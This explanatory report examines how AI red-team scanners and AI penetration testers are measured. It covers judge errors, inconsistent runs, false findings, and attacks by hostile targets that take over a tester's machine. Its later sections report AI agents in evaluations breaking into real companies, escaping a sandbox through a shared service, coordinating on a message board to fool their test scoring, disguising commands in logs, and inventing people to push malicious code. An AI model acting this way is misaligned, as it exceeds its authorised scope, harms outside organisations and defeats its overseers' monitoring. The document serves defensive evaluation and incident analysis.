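A red-team scanner has three main parts. An attack generator supplies prompts, either from a stored list or by having another model write them. The scanner sends each prompt to the target, which is the model or product under test. A judge then labels each reply 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it did not. The attack success rate is the average label:

attack success rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ E(xᵢ, yᵢ)

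Here N is the number of attacks, xᵢ is an attack, yᵢ is the target's reply and E is the judge's verdict. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result depends on the judge as well as the target. Some judges are simple rules that search for phrases such as "I cannot". They are consistent and take little compute, but they can misclassify an unusually worded refusal as compliance. Other judges are language models that assess the reply's meaning.

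An attack generator can make a product look safer than it is if the attacks don't suit that product. Drawing on their experience of building an AI penetration tester called Inspectra, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Security* that most scanners let users describe the target only in a short statement of the attacker's goal. The resulting attacks suit a general chatbot rather than a code-review agent with its own tools and documents.

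Scanners can also overlook what the target does. For example, an agent might send a confidential file to an attacker and then write a harmless reply. The Cloud Security Alliance tested PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming software. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* reported gaps in how the software tracks an agent's state and analyses behaviour over long periods.

The effect of a judge's errors is easy to calculate. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then:

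reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Noumi and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 5% of attacks succeed, and the scanner reports success for 90% of those and for 30% of the attacks that fail. The scanner would report a success rate of 33%, and only one in seven of its reported successes would be real. In practice, they found that many of the successful jailbreaks one scanner reported were refusals that quoted the harmful request.

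Such a judge also understates differences between products. With the same judge, a product that fails against 50% of attacks would get a reported rate of 60%. It is ten times as vulnerable as the first product, but its reported rate is less than twice as high.

Missing verdicts can bias the result the other way. Noumi and colleagues confirmed that PyRIT recorded as failed attacks some attempts that its judge could not evaluate, such as errors and blocked replies. If 20 of 100 attacks worked but half of the successful replies were too damaged to judge, a scanner that did this would report a 10% success rate instead of 20%. They expect successful attacks to produce a disproportionate share of these damaged replies, which would make the target look safer than it is. They recommend reporting "unscoreable" as a separate outcome, similar to the "inconclusive" category in AMTSO's draft.

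### Changing only the judge

Erez and colleagues at Fujitsu Research of Europe measured how much Garak's results depend on the judge. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models and collected about 23,000 replies. They had each reply labelled by Garak's own judges, most of which are simple rules, and by Grok-4.1, a language model from xAI. Garak's judges and Grok disagreed about more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and about more than half in six.

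To find out which was right, the researchers used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a referee. It made several checks before each verdict, without access to the other judges' answers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with GPT-5.2 in some of the 22 categories.

| Type of attack | Garak's judge | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to support a false claim | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Asking for malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
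| Asking the model to play an unrestricted character | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Hiding instructions in encoded text | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Raising controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Trying to extract training text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| All 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on a yes-or-no question, so the judge that scored 2% had the answers almost exactly backwards. Neither judge did well on controversial topics, perhaps because the category does not define success clearly. Erez and colleagues suggest rewriting or removing such tests.

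Erez and colleagues also added a margin of uncertainty to each success rate, equal to the share of replies on which Grok-4.1 and the referee disagreed. If two judges disagree on 20% of replies, their success rates can differ by at most 20 percentage points. The margin is therefore a worst case, reached only if all the errors go in the same direction. They report margins of up to 33 points, although the table's 59.5% for controversial topics would imply about 40. With a margin of 33 points, the true rate behind a reported 40% could be anywhere from 7% to 73%.

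The referee also made mistakes. The paper's first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with it on 93%. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, the referee had counted a success that the human had not. As a language model, the referee may also make some of the same mistakes as other language models, in which case Grok-4.1's 89% would be too high. But the referee's mistakes could hardly explain the gaps of 75 points or more in the first two rows.

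Better judges were affordable, since using Grok-4.1 to judge every category added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing only 17 of Garak's judges gave slightly more accurate results than replacing them all, because simple rules worked better in a few categories.

### Judges under attack

Developers usually check LLM judges on ordinary replies, but jailbreaks can produce garbled or evasive ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges' verdicts with human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges were only slightly better than chance at separating harmful replies from harmless ones.

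That sample was unusually difficult because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that make up most replies in a typical test, so a judge's accuracy across a whole test would be much higher. However, a scanner counts the flagged replies as successes, so errors among them inflate the success rate.

Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from these errors. One method, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps a reply that the judge considers harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, 10,000 attempts would yield about ten false successes against a model that never complied. Schwinn and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. A full correction also has to account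 for successes the judge missed:

true rate = reported rate × precision ÷ recall

In the earlier example, 33% × 14% ÷ 90% gives the true rate of about 5%.

### Judging the same attack again

A judge can also give inconsistent verdicts. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four jailbreak methods on five open models, with two versions of Meta's Llama Guard as judges. They first counted an attack as successful after one harmful verdict, then required ten in a row. The stricter rule lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 set-ups. For example, the rate for a method called PAIR fell from 96% to 80%.

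The drop disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, so randomness in the judge had caused it. The effect was larger at a temperature of 1. With another attack method, Crescendo, 32% of attacks passed all ten evaluations at that temperature, compared with 86% at zero.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts overstate success, but the drop alone does not prove this. A judge that correctly labels a harmful reply 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. The strict rule therefore rejects some real successes, and only human labels could show which rate is closer to the truth. Setting the temperature to zero does not settle the question, because a consistent judge can repeat the same mistake.

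Jailbreak methods normally stop searching as soon as one prompt appears to work. The researchers also tried requiring ten harmful verdicts before accepting a prompt, which raised the share of accepted prompts that later passed ten more checks by 12 to 30 percentage points. Two laboratories could therefore publish very different success rates for the same method without either making a mistake. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, so it is probably more trustworthy than the rates. The paper gives the number of test prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another, which makes the precision of all these figures hard to judge.

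### One target, 400 penetration tests

AI penetration testers can also give different results from run to run. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models attack a server with three deliberately weak services: a website, a remote login and a file store. Each model made 100 attempts with the same instructions and a limit of 25 steps.

| Model | Runs that broke into all three services | Different sequences of attack stages | Main reasons for falling short |
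|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | Gave up early (8), ran out of steps (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 | Provider's servers failed (39) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | Ran out of steps (23), declared itself finished too soon (21) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 69 | Declared itself finished too soon (52), gave up early (20) |

The most worrying failures for a customer are the 52 runs in which Qwen reported that it had finished when it had not yet broken into all three services. Unless the report listed what the agent had and had not tried, the customer could easily assume the untested services were secure.

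Test software can misreport results, as it did for Claude. An early draft of the study reported that Claude refused to continue in 42% of its runs. Erdem checked the logs and found that every one was an error message from Anthropic's overloaded servers, which the software had recorded as a refusal. The outage also made Claude look less capable as the night went on. It exploited the website in 84% of its first 50 runs but only 54% of the last 50. Claude also ran by mistake at a higher temperature than the other models, so the variety of its attack sequences cannot be compared with theirs.

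These models are old, and the server's weaknesses were simple. The software also told the models which stages to follow and prompted them to move on when they got stuck. Current models would probably do better on this server, but real applications are harder, and an agent without such prompting might be less consistent.

Repeated runs can make up for some of the misses if the tester combines their findings. Qwen exploited the website's flaw in 44% of its runs. If runs are independent, five of them have a 94% chance of finding it at least once. Harder flaws need many more runs. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes a researcher who asked OpenAI's o3 model 100 times to look for a flaw in part of the Linux kernel. Only eight attempts identified it, even though the researcher had told the model what kind of flaw to look for. At that rate,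 a tester would need 36 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it.

Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each model and target. Earlier studies typically made between one and ten. Thirty runs would measure a success rate near 50% to within about 18 percentage points, so they would reveal only large differences between models.

### How likely are two runs to match?

Two of Inspectra's customers independently told Noumi and colleagues that repeated scans of the same code with the same model version had produced different numbers of findings. The researchers do not say how large the differences were, but they explain them with a simple bound.

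Suppose a scan involves L random decisions, such as which file to open next. Suppose also that two runs make the same choice at any given decision with probability at most k. To follow exactly the same path, they must match at the first decision, then at the second, and so on. The probability that they match at all L decisions is therefore at most:

k × k × … × k = k^L

With k = 0.99 and L = 100, this is about 37%. Even that value of k assumes a very predictable agent. An agent with two options would have to pick the same one about 99.5% of the time for two runs to agree 99% of the time. Inspectra lets each of its six reconnaissance agents take up to 60 turns, or 360 in total. If each turn involved one such decision, two runs that used all 360 turns would match throughout less than 3% of the time.

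Noumi and colleagues recommend taking decisions away from the model where possible, for example by using fixed rules to sort files, and consider this far more effective than lowering the temperature. The formula supports that preference less strongly than they suggest, because halving the number of decisions from 100 to 50 and halving the chance of a mismatch from 1% to 0.5% each raise the limit from 37% to about 61%.

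Different paths can still lead to the same report. An agent might test the login page before the search page in one run and after it in the next, and find the same flaw both times. Software can then merge duplicate findings, sort them and assign severity from a fixed table, which removes differences in wording and order. In Erdem's study, GPT-4o-mini's 56 fully successful runs followed 56 different sequences of stages, yet all broke into the same three services.

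A customer should therefore compare findings rather than paths or totals. Noumi and colleagues measure agreement between two reports by dividing the number of findings in both by the number in at least one. If one run reports 10 flaws and another 12, with 8 in common, agreement is 8 ÷ 14, or 57%, although the totals look similar. High agreement does not make the findings correct, since both runs may repeat the same false finding or miss the same flaw.

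### False findings and executable proof

One way to check a reported weakness is to exploit it. A proof of concept is a small program or series of requests that demonstrates the attack. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) describes a system that generates one for each suspected flaw, runs it in an isolated environment, and records whether it reaches the vulnerable code. If the system cannot run the exploit, the report lists what remains unproven. Testing flaws this way avoids relying on an LLM judge, which the wording of the original report might sway.

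A working demonstration proves only that an attack works in the environment where it was run. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, each with a proof of concept. The agents set up local copies of the applications and ran their attacks there, but many of the findings were still false. Some attacks worked only in the local copy because the agents had overlooked settings that differ in the live application.

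The demonstration can also prove the wrong thing. In the 2025 talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW, which sells an AI penetration tester, showed an agent that appeared to have stolen a password file. Because of a misplaced quotation mark, it had read the file on its own computer. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) says that an attacker who can fake the observed evidence can also push a false finding to the top of the queue.

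A stronger check would use a secret that the agent could get only by exploiting the flaw. The tester could place a random string in another user's account and ask the agent to retrieve it. Ordinary software, not the agent, would then check whether the returned string matches. This works well for data theft but less well for flaws that depend on business rules, such as a manager being able to approve their own expenses.

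There is little evidence on commercial tools from anyone but their vendors. The best is in Carettoni and Trummer's *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, a 2026 study in which the security consultancy Doyensec tested products from Aikido and XBOW. Doyensec picked two open-source applications at random from a list of 442 and checked every finding by hand. According to a summary by Frelas on Aikido's website, 4% of Aikido's findings and 3% of XBOW's were false. Doyensec agreed with 69% of Aikido's severity ratings and 68% of XBOW's, so the tools were much better at identifying real flaws than at rating their severity.

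Aikido paid for the test and had some say in its constraints. Doyensec says Aikido had no part in collecting or presenting the results, and that different staff collected and analysed the data. But Aikido says it commissioned the comparison because it expected to do well, and a company expecting to do badly might never have paid for one. XBOW's 3% is more convincing, since Aikido had no reason to flatter a competitor. A test on two applications cannot establish a general error rate.

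Strobes, another vendor, says in its *Autonomous Pentesting Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) that its tool produced 45 findings on one of the same applications, none of them false. Strobes ran the assessment itself. Even if every finding was correct, zero errors in 45 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 6.4%, so the result would not show that Strobes' tool is more accurate than the other two.

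### Correcting the errors

If people label a sample of replies, a tester can estimate the judge's error rates and correct the reported success rate. This means rearranging the earlier formula:

true rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the judge in the first example, (33% − 30%) ÷ (90% − 30%) gives the correct answer of 5%. But the tester has to estimate f, the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes. If people labelled 100 failed attacks and the judge had counted 30 of them as successes, f could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%, and the corrected rate anywhere from 0% to 16%, even if the tester knew s exactly. For a judge that wrongly counted only 2 of the 100, the range would be about 0% to 7%, so human labels are most useful when the judge is already good.

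The labelled replies also have to resemble those in the test. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges' accuracy depends on the attack, the target model and the subject. Erez and colleagues' results vary so much between categories that applying a single correction to all of them could make some rates less accurate.

A second judge can remove many false successes if it makes different mistakes from the first. Noumi and colleagues calculate what would happen if a second judge rechecked only the attacks that the first had counted as successes. In their example, 50 of 1,000 attacks truly succeed. The first judge counts 330 as successes, of which 45 are real. The second accepts 85% of the real successes and 10% of the false ones, leaving about 67, of which 38 are real. Precision rises from 14% to 57%, but the number of real successes missed rises from 5 to about 12.

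This calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Two judges built on the same model may make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little. Using judges from different companies does not guarantee an improvement either. When Erez and colleagues took the majority vote of Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4, it matched the referee's verdict 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 did alone.

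Rechecking can also discard real findings from penetration tests and code scanners. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed 1,411 genuine vulnerabilities and dismissed 314, or 22%, as false alarms. It dismissed less than 3% of the flaws in several common injection categories, where it could trace an attacker's input through the code. It did much worse on less visible weaknesses, sometimes because it assumed protections that did not exist. A tool that rechecks findings this way should keep the dismissed ones so that a person can review a sample.

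Buyers could weigh these trade-offs if testing tools' documentation included the error rates that CSET found missing. Useful documentation would give the judge's two error rates for each type of attack and the number of attempts the judge could not score. Monteuuis and colleagues would also require it to state the judge's temperature and the number of harmful verdicts needed, both when generating attacks and when evaluating them.

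Penetration testers are harder to measure. Checking every finding shows what share are false, but not what share of flaws the tool missed, because nobody knows how many a real application contains. Doyensec left missed vulnerabilities out of its comparison for this reason. A vendor can measure recall on a server with planted flaws, as Erdem did, but the result covers only the kinds of flaw planted there.

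## Can a testing tool harm its user or outsiders?

An AI penetration tester can harm both its user and outsiders. In a 2026 study of 12 open-source tools, researchers who controlled the system under test could take over the tester's computer when it used any of 10 of them. In the same year, AI models taking cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of real companies that had no part in those tests, even though nobody was trying to mislead the models.

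### How a target can attack its tester

An AI penetration tester usually has two main parts, an orchestrator and a worker. The orchestrator runs the language model, keeps its notes and sends the model's chosen commands to the worker, which carries them out. The worker is typically a container (a walled-off environment that shares a computer with other software) with hacking tools installed, and it is normally the only part that communicates with the target. Both parts usually run on the computer of the operator, the person who started the test.

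The target can influence an AI penetration testing tool because the tool's model chooses its next command after reading what the target sends back, such as web pages, files and error messages. Whoever controls the target can write that material, just as attackers write much of what a triage model reads. But the testing tool can also run programs, often with the highest privileges in its environment. The risk exists even when a company tests servers it trusts, because an intruder could have taken one over before the test began.

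Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, examined 12 popular open-source tools and seven language models. Their attacker controls the target and nothing else, and does not know who is running the test or with which tool. The researchers turned on the strongest optional protections, assumed that users had replaced default passwords, and assumed that the worker starts afresh after each test. They divide an attack into five stages:

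1. The attacker gets the agent to run something that gives the attacker control of the worker.
2. The attacker moves from the worker to more valuable parts of the system, usually the orchestrator.
3. The attacker changes the tool's own files so that control survives when the user resets the worker.
4. The attacker breaks out of the container.
5. The attacker controls the operator's machine and can go on to attack the rest of the organisation.

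The researchers avoided prompt injection in the first stage because they found that current models mostly recognise it. Instead, their fake target offered a program that seemed necessary to finish the job. The agents inspected the program, judged it safe and ran it. Like the cover stories that mislead triage models, this approach contained no instruction that the model could refuse.

They tried this with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on three fake targets, using the prompts and tool interfaces of ten of the products. The attack succeeded in 176 of 180 runs. In the other four, the model declined to start a penetration test, so the attack worked every time a test began. The agents' instructions included a warning that the environment was untrusted.

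How far an attack got through the later stages depended on how the developers had connected the tool's parts. Some tools let the worker write to folders from which the orchestrator later loads programs or settings. Others let the worker reach the orchestrator's internal services without a password. Pasquini and colleagues could take over the worker in all 12 tools, steal at least the keys for paid access to the language model in 11, and compromise the operator's machine in 10. Three of those 10 tools had no container around the worker. Of the nine tools that did isolate the worker, the isolation failed in all but Artemis and STRIX.

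The study recorded the 176 successes in a shared test framework that copied the tools' prompts and interfaces. It used only three fake targets and ran each combination once. It did not cover closed commercial products, which may separate their parts better. However, the weaknesses in the later stages are ordinary design errors that a better language model would not fix.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) had earlier compromised one of these tools, an open-source framework called CAI. In *Cybersecurity AI*, they tried 14 variants of prompt injection on it, and all of them worked, the quickest within 20 seconds. They then added four layers of defence and reported that none of the attacks got through. The first author works for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI. A year later, CAI was among the ten tools through which Pasquini and colleagues reached the operator's machine, using an attack that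 contained no injected instructions. Success in blocking known attacks was again little evidence that a new one would fail.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore propose that developers assume the language model is malicious and may issue any command, and design the system so that a hostile worker can do little damage. In the tools the researchers studied, the worker would be unable to change anything the orchestrator runs, and internal services would check who was calling them. Progent and CaMeL, described earlier, apply similar reasoning to an agent's actions. The researchers also argue that a tool that can contain a manipulated model can contain one that makes a mistake. The incidents of 2026 suggest that containing mistakes is at least as important.

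### Claude models in real systems

The most detailed account of such an incident is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four cases in which Claude models entered real systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

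| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and user data from a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
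| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's online application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

Anthropic's first report on the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), names the outside testing company Irregular as the partner whose environment was involved. Neither company knew about the open connection. The malicious package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it.

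Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident, and found three cases the next day, the earliest from April. By 30 July it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. The search missed the January case involving Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

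In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had repeatedly written that the systems they encountered were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers added clearer signs that the systems were real to the original transcript and restarted Mythos 5 from points within it. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model shown the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to identify them as real.

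This is good evidence that Mythos 5 discounted the information it had, but that doesn't explain every case. Opus 4.7 identified the company correctly and attacked it without checking whether it had permission. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, it went ahead much less often. The internal research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued in most reruns.

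Newer models take harmful actions less often, but still too often to be relied on. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the 30% figure may not apply to real systems.

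The models had run without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products, because the tests were meant to measure the models' full ability. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. However, a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run can repeat the model's mistakes. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

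### The same fault at other companies

In Meta's incident, the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and the outside tester was again Irregular, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Mann also cites one source who said the model had changed another company's internal systems. Irregular said the incident came from the same environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). Meta would not give NPR (2026) more details of what the model did, so outsiders cannot judge whether the model had reason to think the target was fictional.

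An OpenAI model also attacked a real website in one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI explained in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the fictional target's name matched a real domain and that the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The Opus 4.7 case was similar, which suggests that evaluators should check invented company names as carefully as network settings.

Irregular told CyberScoop that it was introducing new protocols to prevent such errors. It also argued that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. That is a reasonable argument for opening a connection on purpose, but not an excuse for one that nobody knew about.

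### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI itself ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes this case from the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic because an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. The agents were supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose main opening was an internal service that supplied software packages. They used that service to leave messages for one another and then to get out of the sandbox.

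OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe several missed chances to stop them:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
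- On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents started a new message board and reached the internet through a different flaw.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

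Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Its language-model triage system had linked the signals that revealed the attack, one of the few documented cases of such a tool succeeding against a real and capable attacker. The company closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to the police. Commercial models refused to help with the forensic work. The company also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

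METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the software that scored their tests. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised Hugging Face as a real company outside the scope of their task. A few therefore refused to take part, but others went ahead.

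OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had not applied such monitoring to these evaluations. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. It now requires monitoring for all tests in which its most capable models use tools, and has built more isolated sandboxes.

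### A test with the internet left on

A case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that agents can cause harm even without a network configuration error. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access while they tried to solve a hacking exercise. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

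In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself. AISI is now adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and will require a reason for granting internet access.

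### Environment, model or oversight?

Three faults could explain these incidents. The environment may have exposed real systems, the model may have discounted evidence that they were real, or the evaluator may have failed to monitor the test. The published evidence supports some of these explanations more than others.

| Incident | Flawed environment | Model discounted evidence | Weak oversight |
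|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Yes, an open internet connection | Yes, supported by the reruns | Yes, no live monitoring |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Yes, and a real company's name | No, it recognised the company as real | Yes, no live monitoring |
| Meta | Yes, according to Irregular | No published evidence | Too little detail to judge |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes, unknown flaws and possibly impossible tasks | No, some agents recognised a real company | Yes, staff let a run continue after an alert |
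| AISI | Partly, since access was deliberate but some tasks wrongly appeared unsolvable | Unclear, according to AISI | Yes, detection took three days |

The evidence for poor environments and weak oversight is strong because it rests on network settings, dates and alerts, and because the organisations responsible admitted these problems themselves. The evidence about models is harder to interpret, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its actions. Anthropic's reruns are more convincing than the reasoning alone. Its September explanation is more credible than its July one because it reflects worse on the company's own product.

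Mistaking real systems for simulations explains only some of the models' attacks, because Opus 4.7 and some of OpenAI's agents continued after recognising that the target was real. Telling these models more clearly that they were on the real internet would not have been enough to stop them, although telling them what they were allowed to attack might have helped.

For an ordinary buyer, the risk to outsiders is probably lower than these cases suggest, because the models in them ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and software could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The risk to the user may not be lower, because Pasquini and colleagues' attack worked on models that anyone could buy access to.

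### What a buyer or host can require

The network should enforce the limits of a test, regardless of the model's instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model itself, and verify these restrictions before every evaluation. A company testing its own systems would also have to allow traffic to the approved targets. The check should cover shared internal services, because OpenAI's agents escaped through one.

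The prompt should still define the scope. Anthropic recommends telling the agent not to use the internet rather than telling it that there is no internet, which may be false. It also asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable, since agents that get stuck tend to look for other ways to complete the task. In a penetration test, the equivalent would be to check that the target is online and to tell the agent that finding nothing is acceptable.

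The agent should have its own credentials, with access only to what the test needs, and the host should cancel them afterwards. OpenAI had given many workloads the same login to its package service, and agents used it first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator access. The language model's API keys should stay outside the worker, where a hostile target cannot reach them.

Logs also need protection from the agent. METR found that agents had disguised some of the commands they ran in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its own monitors use. A buyer can rely less on either finding by asking for network records from a separate system, which would show where traffic went even if the transcript was misleading.

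Someone must also be able to stop the test quickly. Anthropic asks for a live monitor that checks each run against the agreed scope and ends any that violates it. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A buyer could ask for a similar rule, the name of the person on call, and a demonstration that the stop control works. In Anthropic's incidents, individual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so even a slow response could have cut most of them short.

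Finally, the contract should specify whom the tester must notify if an agent leaves the agreed scope, and how soon. Those notified should include affected outsiders, who may not know that anything has happened. The contract should also require the tester to search earlier runs for the same fault. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) released a letter in August calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for evaluations of the most advanced models. Accreditation of evaluators might eventually cover some of these duties, but a buyer can write them into a contract now.

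## What do independent product tests show?

Products with similar claims can perform very differently in independent tests, but the tests reveal little about the AI inside the products. In a March 2026 comparison of 12 cloud firewalls, the best scored 98.5% for security and the worst 36.3%. The laboratory that ran the comparison planned to publish results for AI firewalls in July 2026, but none seem to have appeared. Vendors can often decline to take part, learn the outline of a test in advance and advertise only their best scores, so a high score may partly reflect those choices.

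### How laboratories run tests and earn money

A vendor can commission a product test, as Aikido did when Doyensec compared Aikido's tool with XBOW's, or a laboratory can charge vendors to take part. SecureIQLab, a laboratory in Austin, Texas, funds its comparative tests itself and then sells vendors the right to use the results in their marketing.

Under this arrangement, a vendor cannot stop a test that is going badly by refusing to pay. But a vendor with a poor score has little reason to buy a badge, so the laboratory probably earns more when products do well. The 62-point spread in SecureIQLab's firewall scores suggests that this incentive has not led it to inflate every product's score.

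SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) sets out the plan for its test of AI firewalls:

1. **Selection.** The laboratory considered 18 products, including ones from Google, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. It looked for market leaders, products that analysts or customers had recommended, and newcomers with a different approach. If a vendor did not volunteer, the laboratory could buy the product.
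2. **Configuration, by 1 May.** Each product would run with the vendor's recommended default settings and no custom rules. Vendors could comment on the set-up.
3. **Testing, from 18 May.** Automated scripts would run the attacks, and human testers would try to evade the products.
4. **Review, from 22 June.** Vendors would see their preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them. SecureIQLab would retest only after confirmed configuration errors, apply any scoring change to every product and have the final word.
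5. **Publication, on 20 July.** The laboratory would release a report on each product and a comparison of them all.

Tests that use default settings show what a customer gets without tuning the product, which is useful because many customers never tune it. These tests may understate how well a product performs for a customer that would configure it carefully, such as a bank.

The review stage corrects real mistakes but tends to raise scores. Suppose a product stops 70 of 100 attacks, but the testers wrongly record five of its successes as failures and five of its failures as successes. Its preliminary score is still 70%, because the errors cancel out. The vendor has an incentive to dispute only the false failures. If it wins those disputes, its final score is 75%.

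### What compliance with AMTSO's standard means

Laboratories often advertise that a test complies with a standard from AMTSO, the industry body whose guidelines for agentic products appeared earlier. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) covers how testers and vendors should behave. A draft, *Testing Protocol Standards for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2017), describes its subject as the information testers and vendors must exchange and how they should exchange it. AMTSO's stated aim is to make testing fair for vendors and transparent for buyers.

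SecureIQLab used version 1.3 of the standard and wrote its plan with AMTSO's *Test Plan Template and Usage Directions* (2020). In a signed statement, the laboratory promised to:

- announce the test on AMTSO's website
- analyse all the products fairly and equally
- tell participants about any known imbalance in the design
- disclose its funding and any material conflicts of interest
- charge no extra fee for being a test subject, although the standard lets laboratories charge for participation

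These promises cover how a laboratory conducts a test. A laboratory could keep all of them while using attacks so easy that every product passed. Compliance is also different from accreditation, which concerns the laboratory's competence.

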